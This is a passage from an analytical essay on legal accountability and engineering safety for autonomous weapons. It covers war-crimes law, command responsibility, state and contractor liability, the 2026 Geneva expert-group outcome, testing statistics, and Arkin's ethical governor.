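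National criminal law often covers more conduct than the law of war crimes. In South Africa, a person who kills someone through negligence commits culpable homicide, so a prosecutor in the Lohatlha case would not have needed to prove intent or even recklessness. But the police found no negligence and sent their file to the provincial director of public prosecutions, who was expected to order an inquest, a public hearing into whether anyone was to blame for a death.

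The law of war crimes did not apply because South Africa was not at war. If the same gun had fired on villagers during a war, the International Criminal Court would have had no one to convict, since nobody had directed the shells at them. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, a prosecutor would have had to show that an officer knew the gun might swing out of control and fired it anyway. The officer probably did not know of that risk if the manufacturer had not disclosed the earlier failure.

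### Commanders whose subordinates commit no crime

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for crimes that subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must show that a military commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them or to have the offenders investigated and punished. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

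Command responsibility applies only when a commander fails to prevent or punish a crime. A drone has no intentions that a court could examine, so it commits no crime, and its commander cannot be held liable under this doctrine for what it does. The doctrine still attracts people who want to prosecute misuse of autonomous weapons because it covers commanders who "should have known" about a crime. That standard of knowledge is close to negligence and far below virtual certainty, and a commander who never asked how often her drones err seems to meet it.

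In 2008, the appeal judges of the Yugoslav tribunal overturned the convictions of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander at Srebrenica, for failing to prevent the murder and cruel treatment of Serb prisoners. Nobody disputed that the prisoners had suffered these crimes. But the trial judges had not established that any of his subordinates was criminally responsible for them, which was required to convict him as their commander.

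Schieman uses the al-Janabi murders to show how superiors can share fault for someone else's actions. The case is therefore a poor legal precedent for robots, because it involved a guilty subordinate, Green. If an officer ignored equally clear warnings about a drone and it killed the same family, her moral fault might be as great, but a court could not convict her under this doctrine.

The doctrine still applies to the people between the commander and the machine. If a drone crew deliberately attacks a market and their colonel ignores the reports, he is liable. If the crew was merely careless about where it sent the drone, the crew has committed no crime under the Rome Statute on which to base a case against him. The high standard of intent for war crimes therefore also protects superiors, even though a lower standard applies to them.

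Governments could write a rule that makes a commander guilty if she should have known that a weapon under her control would attack civilians and did not stop it. This would remove the subordinate from the doctrine of command responsibility and in effect create a crime of negligently using a weapon. The rule would apply equally to a commander who fires worn-out artillery. Many governments would resist it because it would also expose officers to prison for errors of judgement in battle.

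Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so a prosecutor could not have relied on it at Lohatlha even if the deaths had happened in war. The gun was not a subordinate, and the inquiry found no subordinate who had committed a crime.

### States that owe compensation but seldom pay it

A state is responsible under international law if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out these rules in 2001. Armed forces act for the state, so an unlawful attack by an army's drone counts as the state's conduct. Nobody has to show which officer or engineer was at fault, which avoids the problem of many hands. The widow of the farmer killed on his tractor would not need to discover who failed to read the engineer's appendix. The state would owe full reparation, and the First Additional Protocol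 also provides for compensation.

She would still have to show that the attack was unlawful. A government could argue that its officers took all feasible precautions and that the farmer died in an accident. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target means that no breach occurred. With an autonomous weapon, they would also have to decide whose mistake to examine, since nobody looked at the tractor and the officer may have had no belief about it.

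Even if the attack was plainly unlawful, the widow would have trouble finding a court to hear her case. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so she would depend on her own government to bring a claim. If she sued the attacking state in her own country, it could usually claim immunity. In 2012, the ICJ ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi forced labour and massacres sue Germany in Italian courts.

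She could also sue in the courts of the attacking state. Some victims' relatives tried this in Germany after an air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in September 2009. A German colonel, Georg Klein, had ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen, and the bombs killed about a hundred people, many of them villagers collecting fuel. German prosecutors closed their investigation because Klein had believed only insurgents were there. In 2016, Germany's highest civil court dismissed the relatives' claims and held that the German law on liability for officials' conduct did not cover military operations abroad. Germany had paid families 5,000 dollars each, but the payments were voluntary.

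Governments sometimes pay more when another government presses them. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

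The soldiers at Lohatlha were serving their own state, so South African law governed any claims by their families. It generally gives the families of workers killed on the job fixed benefits and bars them from suing the employer, whether or not the employer was careless. Soon after the accident, each bereaved family received 6,000 rand for the funeral and other expenses, and families of the wounded received 3,000 rand for travel, according to a parliamentary reply reproduced by People's Assembly, a South African parliamentary monitoring site. The reply states that this was not public money. Such payments help with immediate costs but do not settle who was liable.

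### The company that made the weapon

Product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A single item may depart from its design, the design itself may be unreasonably dangerous, or the company may have failed to warn about a danger. Machine-learning software fits the first kind badly, because a drone that mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher may be identical to every other drone the company sold. To prove a design defect, an American claimant must often describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. In the drone case, she would have to show that different training images would have taught the program to recognise tractors without making it worse at something else. Experts could test this only if the company gave them the program and its training data.

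The company's warnings go to the army, so a farmer harmed by the robot never sees them. Because a weapon is meant to destroy things, a claimant also has to distinguish the danger it should pose from the danger it should not.

American law gives military contractors further protection. In 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards and would not open against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a defect in the design of military equipment if three conditions hold:

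- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that the government often deliberately trades off safety against military performance, and that juries should not reverse these decisions by making contractors pay. This makes sense for a hatch, because an official can inspect its drawings. If the government specifies only that a program must recognise trucks in 98 images out of 100, it has arguably not approved whatever the program learned to meet that requirement, and the contractor might lose the defence. Contractors can respond by asking the military to approve the training data and test results in detail, which would move more of the responsibility to the state.

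The condition about warnings requires the contractor to disclose only the dangers it knows about, not those it could have discovered, and this weakness matters more for learned software than for hatches. A company that never tested its drone over farmland knows of no problem with tractors and has nothing to disclose. Its ignorance could therefore help it in court, although a designer who avoided looking for a weakness is morally at fault.

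American law can also bar claims over civilians killed in combat. Relatives of some passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system, alleging that its design was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims. American law preserves the government's immunity for the combat activities of its armed forces in wartime, and the judges held that this also barred the claims against the manufacturers. They reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force, and they applied this to the passengers, whom the crew had mistaken for the enemy.

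At Lohatlha, the manufacturer was the most promising defendant. If it knew that a pin had failed abroad and said nothing, the families could have argued that it failed to warn the army. They would have had to prove negligence, since South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal had refused in 2003 to hold manufacturers liable without it. Under the *Boyle* conditions, an American contractor that kept quiet about a known danger would have lost its special defence.

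The families would have needed the engineers' evidence for such a claim, but the army did not publish the board's report. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) reports that an opposition party, the Freedom Front Plus, accused Lekota of breaking a promise of openness. Eight days later, he summarised the findings but did not name the manufacturer, and said the department had not decided whether to act against it. The report was still secret under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, the chief of the defence force was to tell her the findings in person if she asked, because the matter was sensitive. None of these accounts mentions a court holding a person or company liable.

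The Lohatlha accident was in one respect easy to investigate, because the fault was a sheared pin and inspectors could open the other 47 guns to look for the same fault. A fault in what a program has learned leaves no broken part to find. If a drone destroys itself in the attack, the images that led it to fire may also be lost.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States holds that existing law already assigns responsibility. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that, under American policy, commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a weapon remain accountable throughout its life and cannot transfer that accountability to the machine. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, defends a similar view in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). American military law also punishes negligent homicide and dereliction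 of duty, so a careless officer can go to prison without having committed a war crime. On this view, there is no more reason to expect a conviction every time a drone goes astray than every time an artillery shell does.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that the law leaves a gap in responsibility for harm done by fully autonomous weapons. A machine cannot be guilty of a crime, and commanders and programmers would escape conviction unless they meant the weapon to attack civilians or, in limited circumstances, should have stopped it. Immunity and the difficulty of proof would defeat most civil claims. The report concludes that governments should ban these weapons before armies acquire them.

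The American position shows that people have duties, but not that courts will enforce them. Negligence charges depend on an army's willingness to prosecute its own officers over foreign victims, and the army usually runs the inquiry into the death as well. But most of the obstacles in *Mind the Gap* also protect people who use ordinary weapons, so a ban on autonomous weapons would leave those obstacles in place. The Kunduz villagers and the airline passengers died because people misread a situation, and no court convicted anyone or ordered compensation for their deaths.

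Autonomy changes the evidence about a person's state of mind. German prosecutors could ask Colonel Klein what he believed about the people around the tankers and compare his answer with what his informant and the aircrew had told him. If he had been lying, they might have proved it. When a drone chooses its own target, prosecutors can ask the officer only about the launch. This may make it easier to pass off some deliberate or reckless attacks as software errors.

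### Paying without proof of fault

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon can commit a serious violation of the law of war even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She would make states liable for "war torts", while individuals would remain criminally liable for war crimes. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must pay, such as carelessly hitting a cyclist with a car. A state would have to pay for serious violations by its autonomous weapons whether or not it had been careless. Crootof places the burden on states because they can demand better weapons and decide how their forces use them.

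The original proposal covers only violations, so a government could still argue that a particular attack was a lawful accident. Crootof's later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), proposes requiring states to pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act that caused it was lawful, and whatever weapon they used. The state would then owe the mourners' families money even if everyone had taken proper care.

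Extending the rule to all weapons also removes a bad incentive. Suppose a drone would probably kill one civilian in an operation and artillery would kill three. Artillery would be cheaper if the army had to pay only for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, but the drone would be cheaper if the army had to pay for every death.

Governments have accepted liability without fault for some dangerous activities. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, however careful the launch was. When the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union later paid three million. Governments have more reason to refuse such a rule for combat robots, because a state at war can expect to kill civilians and would have to pay much more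 than it does for satellites, which rarely fall on anyone.

A rich state might also keep using a bad weapon and make the payments. Payments do not prevent prosecutors from charging people who acted criminally, but a settlement can reduce the pressure to investigate. A fair scheme would also need a rule for what a country owes when it kills civilians while repelling an invasion. Making the defender pay for all the harm it does seems wrong when the invader caused the fighting, though the victims need the money whoever pays. The main practical obstacle is that states would have to create the court or fund that orders them to pay.

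### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts spent three years working out "elements" for a possible agreement and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair presented the report at a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference and said the agreed elements include measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

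Deutschlandfunk's *Killer-Roboter* (2026) reports that the group had not published the adopted document by 6 September. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), shows what the group's members had provisionally agreed by December. It says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons at all times, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states must ensure that individuals are accountable, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They must also have effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations of the law of war and acting on the results.

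These provisions rule out the excuse that the machine did it, but they do not specify what an individual must have known or intended to be guilty. The draft gives victims no right to compensation and does not address state immunity or contractors' defences. Prosecutors and families would therefore face most of the same obstacles even if the whole draft became binding.

In the last week of talks, delegations disagreed about a text that required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability broadly means that people can reconstruct afterwards what a system did. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records Pakistan's argument that states could neither hold individuals accountable nor investigate effectively unless designers built in traceability and explainability. Russia had objected earlier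 in the same session that the meaning of these terms was unclear. It also wanted to delete the duty to have investigation procedures, which it regarded as interference in states' internal affairs.

The day before the group adopted the report, Peru still listed traceability among the provisions it valued in the draft, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version omits all four terms. That version also leaves out design and development, the stages at which engineers would have to make a weapon traceable. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text, but considers it good enough to start negotiations. Neither Human Rights Watch's summary nor the chair's makes clear whether the final version keeps the duty to investigate.

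Some governments that accepted the report do not think it changes the law. According to the United Nations transcript of the final evening's session, Turkey said that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" in the text reflects only duties each state already has. Russia told the preparatory meeting a few days later that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria regretted the late deletions and wanted the report to be the basis for negotiating a protocol, an addition to the convention that binds the states that accept it.

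At its November 2026 meeting in Geneva, the review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate" in the mandate. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can prevent the instrument from becoming binding in 2028.

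## Why safe behaviour is hard to specify and test

Even under a binding protocol, engineers would have to turn the law of war into software and show that the software works. They would have to decide in advance what a combat robot should do in every situation it might meet. This is hard because the rules are vague, there are more situations than anyone can list, and the robot may not recognise which situation it is in. Each difficulty needs its own remedy. For example, a clearer rule about surrender would not help a robot that cannot tell a soldier raising his hands from one throwing a grenade.

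### Rules written for people

The rule of proportionality sets no number for how much civilian harm is excessive. Lin and colleagues ask whether an army may kill five civilians to reach one high-ranking combatant, or cause ten million dollars of unnecessary damage. A robot may need exact figures, but nobody has agreed on any. Lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have done. In *Making the Case* (2016), a report in favour of banning fully autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch objects that the answer depends on conditions at the moment of the attack, which a programmer cannot foresee.

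During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. This limit determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. A robot programmed to refuse only strikes above that limit would allow one expected to kill 25 civilians to destroy an empty truck, which would be a crime, and refuse one expected to kill 35 to stop a much larger massacre, which might be lawful.

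Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may open fire, are more specific, but they can conflict. One rule may require troops to defend their comrades under fire while another forbids shooting at mosques, so the two conflict if a sniper fires from a minaret. Lin and colleagues imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents. The robot's sensors detect children inside, and its instructions also require it to minimise civilian casualties. A soldier would radio for advice, but if the robot has no radio link, somebody has to rank its rules before the mission.

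Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wants to build robots that obey the law of war better than soldiers do. In a paper published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he concedes that ethical rules are abstract and imprecise and often conflict in particular situations.

Wood and Rebera go further and argue that nobody can write down good judgement as a set of rules. They say a targeting system might correctly identify enemy soldiers and still miss a reason to spare them. This is a strong objection to hand-written rules but a weaker one to machine learning, because programs learn to recognise faces from examples even though nobody can write down rules for doing it. However, a photograph of a face comes with a correct answer. To learn proportionality, a program would need thousands of past attacks labelled proportionate or excessive, and experienced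 officers would disagree about many of the labels. The program would learn some blend of their opinions, in a form that nobody could inspect.

### More situations than anyone can list

Suppose an engineer describes each situation by 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether a person is armed, in uniform or wounded, and whether children are nearby. These features can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. Reviewing one combination every second without a break would take 34 years. Ten more features would multiply the number of combinations by about a thousand.

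This count exaggerates the problem a little, because many combinations never occur and a single rule can cover a huge number of them. "Never fire at a wounded person", for example, covers half the list. But most rules have exceptions that depend on several features. A man carrying a rifle towards a checkpoint may be an attacker, unless he is a policeman or is holding it by the barrel to hand it in. A wounded soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target. Whoever writes the rules has to anticipate each exception, whereas a soldier can work it out on the spot.

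Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) point out in *Robots in War* that teams of programmers write programs with millions of lines of code, and that no member of the team knows the whole program. Parts of it may therefore interact in ways that nobody has tested. Engineers use machine learning partly because they cannot foresee every situation. But they cannot predict what the robot will learn either, because if they could, they would program that behaviour directly. They therefore do not know what the robot will do in the situations they did not foresee.

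A long checklist can at least keep people from forgetting what they already know. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy's research office, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents and sorted them into 13 groups. They want officials to rewrite the questions as contract requirements that testers can check. This works well for a question about whether the weapon records its actions, but less well for the group on testing. That group calls for tests that represent the complexity of the expected surroundings as far as practicable, which nobody can check without first specifying what the surroundings will contain.

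### Recognising the situation

A rule protecting surrendering soldiers is fairly clear, but soldiers surrender in many ways. They may raise their hands, drop their rifles or wave a shirt, and a badly wounded soldier may be unable to do any of these. Human Rights Watch argues that telling a fighter from someone who has given up requires judging intentions from clues such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language. It argues that people can do this because they identify with other people.

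Children are a hard case too. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, pictures a girl pointing her ice-cream cone at a robot on patrol. Lin and colleagues imagine a girl chasing a ball towards a robot in a building where terrorists are known to hide. They think the robot may be less likely than a frightened soldier to shoot her, because it does not panic. That is an advantage only if the robot recognises her as a child, since it will shoot if it classifies her as an attacker.

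Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) is more confident about machine vision. It cites a Microsoft phone app for blind people that could describe a person's age and clothes, and claims that no technical expert seriously doubted that a military version could identify tanks and soldiers with rifles. Programs that describe photographs are now ordinary consumer products, so the optimism about tanks and rifles was reasonable. But a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats. The photograph may look the same in each case, and a better camera would not show which he is.

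### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's design separates the software that proposes an attack from a second program that can block it. He calls this second program an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to stop steam engines from running too fast. In 2009, with funding from the US Army, Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype on a simulated armed drone. It works as follows:

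1. The drone's control software proposes an action. If the action could kill, it has to pass the governor before it reaches the weapon.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. It retrieves two lists of constraints. Those that forbid an attack come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Those that oblige the drone to attack come from the orders for the mission.
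4. If any forbidding constraint applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the operator.
5. If no forbidding constraint applies, it looks for one that obliges the drone to attack. If it finds none, it also blocks the attack.
6. If the attack has passed so far, the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians. It blocks the attack if even this harm is too great for a target of that importance.

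Let *f*₁ to *f*ₘ be the forbidding constraints and *o*₁ to *o*ₖ the obliging ones. The drone may fire only if every *f* is false and at least one *o* is true. It therefore holds fire by default, including on any kind of target its orders don't cover. If a prohibition and an obligation conflict, the prohibition always overrides the obligation. The drone would not fire on the sniper in the minaret unless the engineers had written an exception for him.

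In one simulated mission, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The researchers had set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so the software proposes to fire. The soldiers are inside the permitted zone, and the drone has identified them with enough confidence. But one of the constraints protects cultural property, which includes the cemetery, so the governor blocks the attack.

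The same constraint could have saved the mourners whom the well-tested drone misidentified as a gun crew. The drone would have held its fire despite this error if the cemetery had been marked on its map. The constraint would not have protected mourners at a grave in an unmarked field.

In another mission, the drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital and a crowded apartment building, with a taxi nearby. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The attack goes ahead because a table allows some civilian deaths for a target of that importance. The researchers invented the table's values for the demonstration. They showed that software can apply a chosen limit on civilian harm, but did not establish what the limit should be.

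The prototype blocked or adjusted attacks as its designers intended, but only in simulation, where the governor started with correct information about who was on the ground. Arkin openly assumed that robots will eventually be able to identify targets accurately and estimate how confident they should be. His governor uses that estimate to rule out any target that the drone has not identified with enough confidence. This safeguard works if confidence is low whenever the identification is wrong, but learned programs can assign high confidence to wrong identifications of things unlike those in their training images. If the governor requires 95% confidence and the camera software identifies the mourners as a gun crew with 97% confidence, the governor treats them as a gun crew.

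In the UNODA paper, Arkin said that research on ethical software was at a very early stage and that its use in battle was "likely a decade or two away". It is not clear what the American military did with his own design. He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand in such projects get "little or no feedback", though the defence department had kept talking to him.

Some constraints need much less from the sensors. Arkin mentions work at the US Naval Postgraduate School on undersea vehicles that search an area while keeping out of forbidden regions. A vehicle only has to know where it is to obey that rule. A governor is more trustworthy when it enforces rules of this kind than when it enforces rules that depend on who somebody is or what they intend.

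### What a clean test record proves

Engineers cannot specify every situation, but they can test the robot in many. If each trial independently has probability *p* of a wrongful attack, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty.

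By this rule, 300 clean trials support a claim that the robot errs less than once in 100 attacks. A claim of less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. At 20 trials a day, that is more than four years without a wrongful attack. One failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. A developer who retrains the software every few weeks would never finish, because the earlier trials were of a different program.

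Simulators can run thousands of trials in a night, but they contain only the situations that somebody put into them. Test ranges have a milder form of the same defect. The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the robot will meet in war. Suppose a drone always mistakes a tractor under a white tarpaulin for a rocket launcher, and such a tractor appears in one test scene in 100,000. The drone has about a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without seeing one. That result would be correct for the test range, but at harvest time one scene in 50 contains such a tractor, so the drone's failure rate is 2,000 times as high.

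Image-recognition programs can become much less accurate when the scene changes. In 2019, researchers in Berkeley collected new photographs by following, as closely as they could, the method used to build ImageNet, a standard test collection. Programs that had done well on the old photographs lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new ones. In the same year, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology photographed household objects from odd angles and in unusual places, and accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points. Programs trained on much larger and more varied collections have since closed much of this gap. But in 2021, researchers at OpenAI found that one such program identified an apple as an iPod after they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on it.

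An enemy would try to trick a combat robot. Project Ploughshares' *Why AI-controlled weapons are a bad idea* points out that AI learns best in stable conditions, but people change their routines when they discover that a machine is tracking them. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about AI and war, describes a trial by the American defence research agency DARPA in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people by having it watch marines walk about. Eight marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

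The marines were trying to avoid detection, but an enemy could also try to make the robot shoot at the wrong people. The chance of failure in a randomly chosen scene is a poor guide to how often the robot will fail against an opponent who looks for the worst scene and repeats it. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, as DARPA in effect did, and find weaknesses that random trials miss. Such tests cannot establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how the ingenuity of eight marines compares with that of an army that has captured the robot and can study it for months. The evidence here also comes from civilian programs and one small trial, and armies publish very little about how well their newest recognition software performs.

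### The first deaths and the typical soldier

If testing cannot reveal every error, some will appear only in use. Lin and colleagues call this the first-generation problem. The maker of an internet program can release it, wait for complaints and send out a correction, but the first sign of an error in a combat robot may be a death. Lin and colleagues note the paradox that deploying robots before knowing the risk to civilians is unjustifiable, yet an army may be unable to learn how large that risk is until the first deaths occur.

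Outsiders may learn little even when a robot fails. In April 2008, news reports said that the US Army had taken several SWORDS out of service in Iraq. These were remote-controlled ground robots armed with machine guns. Early reports claimed the robots had pointed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command. Later reports denied this but said the robots had malfunctioned during development and testing. In 2009, Lin and colleagues thought the full story had still not come out.

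Their 2008 report recommends long testing in stages. The robot would start in places without people, then pass harder and more realistic tests, and meet civilians only at the end. They accept that no amount of testing can rule out terrible mistakes. In their view, an army may deploy robots as soon as tests indicate that the robots' mistakes are, on average, no worse than those of a typical soldier. Soldiers also misidentify people, so demanding perfection from robots might keep soldiers in the field even if they are more dangerous than the robots.

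Arkin argues that robots might do better than soldiers because they do not get angry or frightened and, with no life to protect, can hold their fire when unsure. He adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. Most of these advantages concern self-control, not the ability to recognise a child or a surrender. An army may also give up some of them. Lin and colleagues observe that a robot can cost from 100,000 dollars to several million, and that the enemy might capture and reprogram it, so its owners may want it to shoot back.

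The standard is difficult to apply because nobody has measured how often the typical soldier shoots the wrong person. Lin and colleagues cite a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating a civilian unnecessarily. They infer from such figures that robots have a low standard to beat. But the survey measured misconduct, and a robot that never abuses prisoners may still attack civilians by mistake. An army could get a fairer comparison by putting soldiers through the same tests as the robot, though the soldiers would not fear for their lives as they do in combat.

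A lower average error rate can also hide a greater danger to some people, as it did for the farmers whose tractors the robots mistook for rocket launchers. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot someone in 1 encounter out of 100, and the victim is nearly always a man running from a checkpoint at night. Robots do so in 1 out of 200, but half of their victims are children holding toys. The robots meet the standard and kill fewer people. However, civilians can learn to stop and show their hands around soldiers, and parents can teach this to their children, but they cannot teach them to avoid a mistake that nobody understands. This objection would be much weaker if the robots' error rate were far lower, such as 1 in 10,000, but establishing a rate that low takes 30,000 trials without an error.

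The typical soldier may also be the wrong comparison. An army that can build an autonomous drone can often build one with a remote pilot who approves each target and whose life is not at risk. A robot may do better than a frightened rifleman but worse than that pilot. The law of war requires all feasible precautions, so an army that has a safer way to carry out the same attack cannot justify using the robot by showing that it matched the average soldier.

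Despite these objections, the standard still has some value as a minimum, because a robot that does worse than soldiers in tests should not be used near civilians. Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them, and supports only a cautious first deployment where mistakes would hurt few people.

### Confining robots to bounded zones

An army can make safe behaviour easier to specify by restricting where a robot operates. In the example with 30 yes-or-no features, limiting the robot to a zone in the open sea might fix the answers to 20 of them in advance, because the zone contains no houses, schools, farmers or parked cars. The other ten features combine in only 1,024 ways, which a team of engineers could review one by one. Tests also become more informative, because one empty stretch of sea is much like another. Restricting the robot to a town barely helps, because it fixes hardly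 any of the features.

Lin and colleagues discuss Sharkey's suggestion that armies use combat robots only in "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. The robots would then hardly need to tell civilians from combatants. That presumption is weak because people who are old, ill or looking after someone often stay behind. They keep their legal protection when they do. Soldiers might notice an old woman at a window, whereas a robot designed on the assumption that civilians have left may have no way of recognising her as a civilian.

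They also suggest guarded perimeters with clear warnings, and compare the danger a robot would pose to a trespassing child with that posed by a guard dog. How well the comparison holds depends on the robot. A dog's handler can often call it off before it does serious harm, but a robot armed with a machine gun may kill with its first shot. A perimeter is still easier to specify than a kill box, because the army chooses the place, can fence it and can watch who comes near.

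Human Rights Watch doubts that armies would keep robots within such limits. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area. Before many states banned these weapons, their defenders said that an army could lawfully use them against a military target in an empty desert. Armies then used them in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This precedent is a good reason to distrust restrictions that armies must choose to follow, but a weaker reason to distrust restrictions that the weapon enforces and users cannot easily switch off.

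Boundaries also serve purposes other than safety. Heller (2023) describes Russian Lancet drones in Ukraine that circle a predetermined area and then attack a preselected target without human intervention. Such a limit helps the drone find its target, but whether it protects anyone depends on who else is in the area.

### Targeting weapons instead of people

In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, US Navy engineer John Canning proposed that robots identify and destroy only enemy weapons on their own, and that a human operator take control whenever the target was a person. Before destroying a weapon, the robot would warn the soldier using it, and might use non-lethal means to drive him away. He could then abandon the weapon, or keep using it and risk death.

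Canning wanted to avoid the cost of assigning an operator to every robot. In *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!*, Canning (2009) recounts that the navy's weapons centre at Dahlgren invited military lawyers to a meeting in September 2003 to discuss robots that could decide for themselves when to fire. He argues that there is ample precedent for such robots, since the Phalanx gun, the Captor mine and the Patriot air defence system all attack weapons rather than the people using them, or, as he puts it, the bow or the arrow and not the archer. He also observes that anti-tank mines have caused much less controversy than anti-personnel mines.

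Under the proposal, a robot would have to identify a physical object rather than judge a person's status and intentions. Engineers can describe the shape, radar signature and heat pattern of a warship or a missile launcher in advance. The proposal would even help in Sparrow's case of the surrendering column, because soldiers who had laid down their weapons and walked away would no longer be near a target.

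Targeting weapons rather than people works much less well for small arms. A robot can hardly destroy a rifle in a soldier's hands without hurting him, and Canning accepts that people may still die as a side effect. He quotes a US Air Force lawyer as saying that, in many situations, it makes no legal difference whether an attacker targets the gun or the person holding it. Not every gun is a lawful target, since farmers and policemen own guns too. The girl with the ice-cream cone in Sharkey's example is in as much danger as before if the robot mistakes the cone for a pistol. Lin and colleagues conclude that the proposal postpones the recognition problem but adds a layer of protection.

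An enemy could also trick the robot into attacking civilians. Canning proposes recording the sensor data from each attack, as police cars record traffic stops, so that the army can prove who was to blame. The recording might settle a dispute about responsibility, but it would not protect the civilians.

Canning's distinction survives in current proposals for regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* would not require human control of defences against autonomous weapons, on the grounds that they attack weapons, not people. This exception is sensible for a gun that shoots down small drones over a base. It is riskier for a system that shoots at aircraft, because targeting only objects does not stop it from shooting down an airliner full of passengers.

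Bounded zones and weapon-only targeting work best together. The Phalanx gun nearly combines them, but one hit the USS Missouri in 1991 because the gun's designers had not provided for chaff from a friendly ship.

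## What fail-safe means, and the argument for it

The gun that hit the USS Missouri did roughly what its designers intended, so making it break down less often would not have prevented the accident. Rules and tests do not remove every error from any combat robot, so engineers also have to ask how much harm the robot can do when it goes wrong. When something goes wrong, a fail-safe machine moves to a safe state, a condition in which it does little or no harm.

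### Fail-safe, reliable, fail-operational and foolproof

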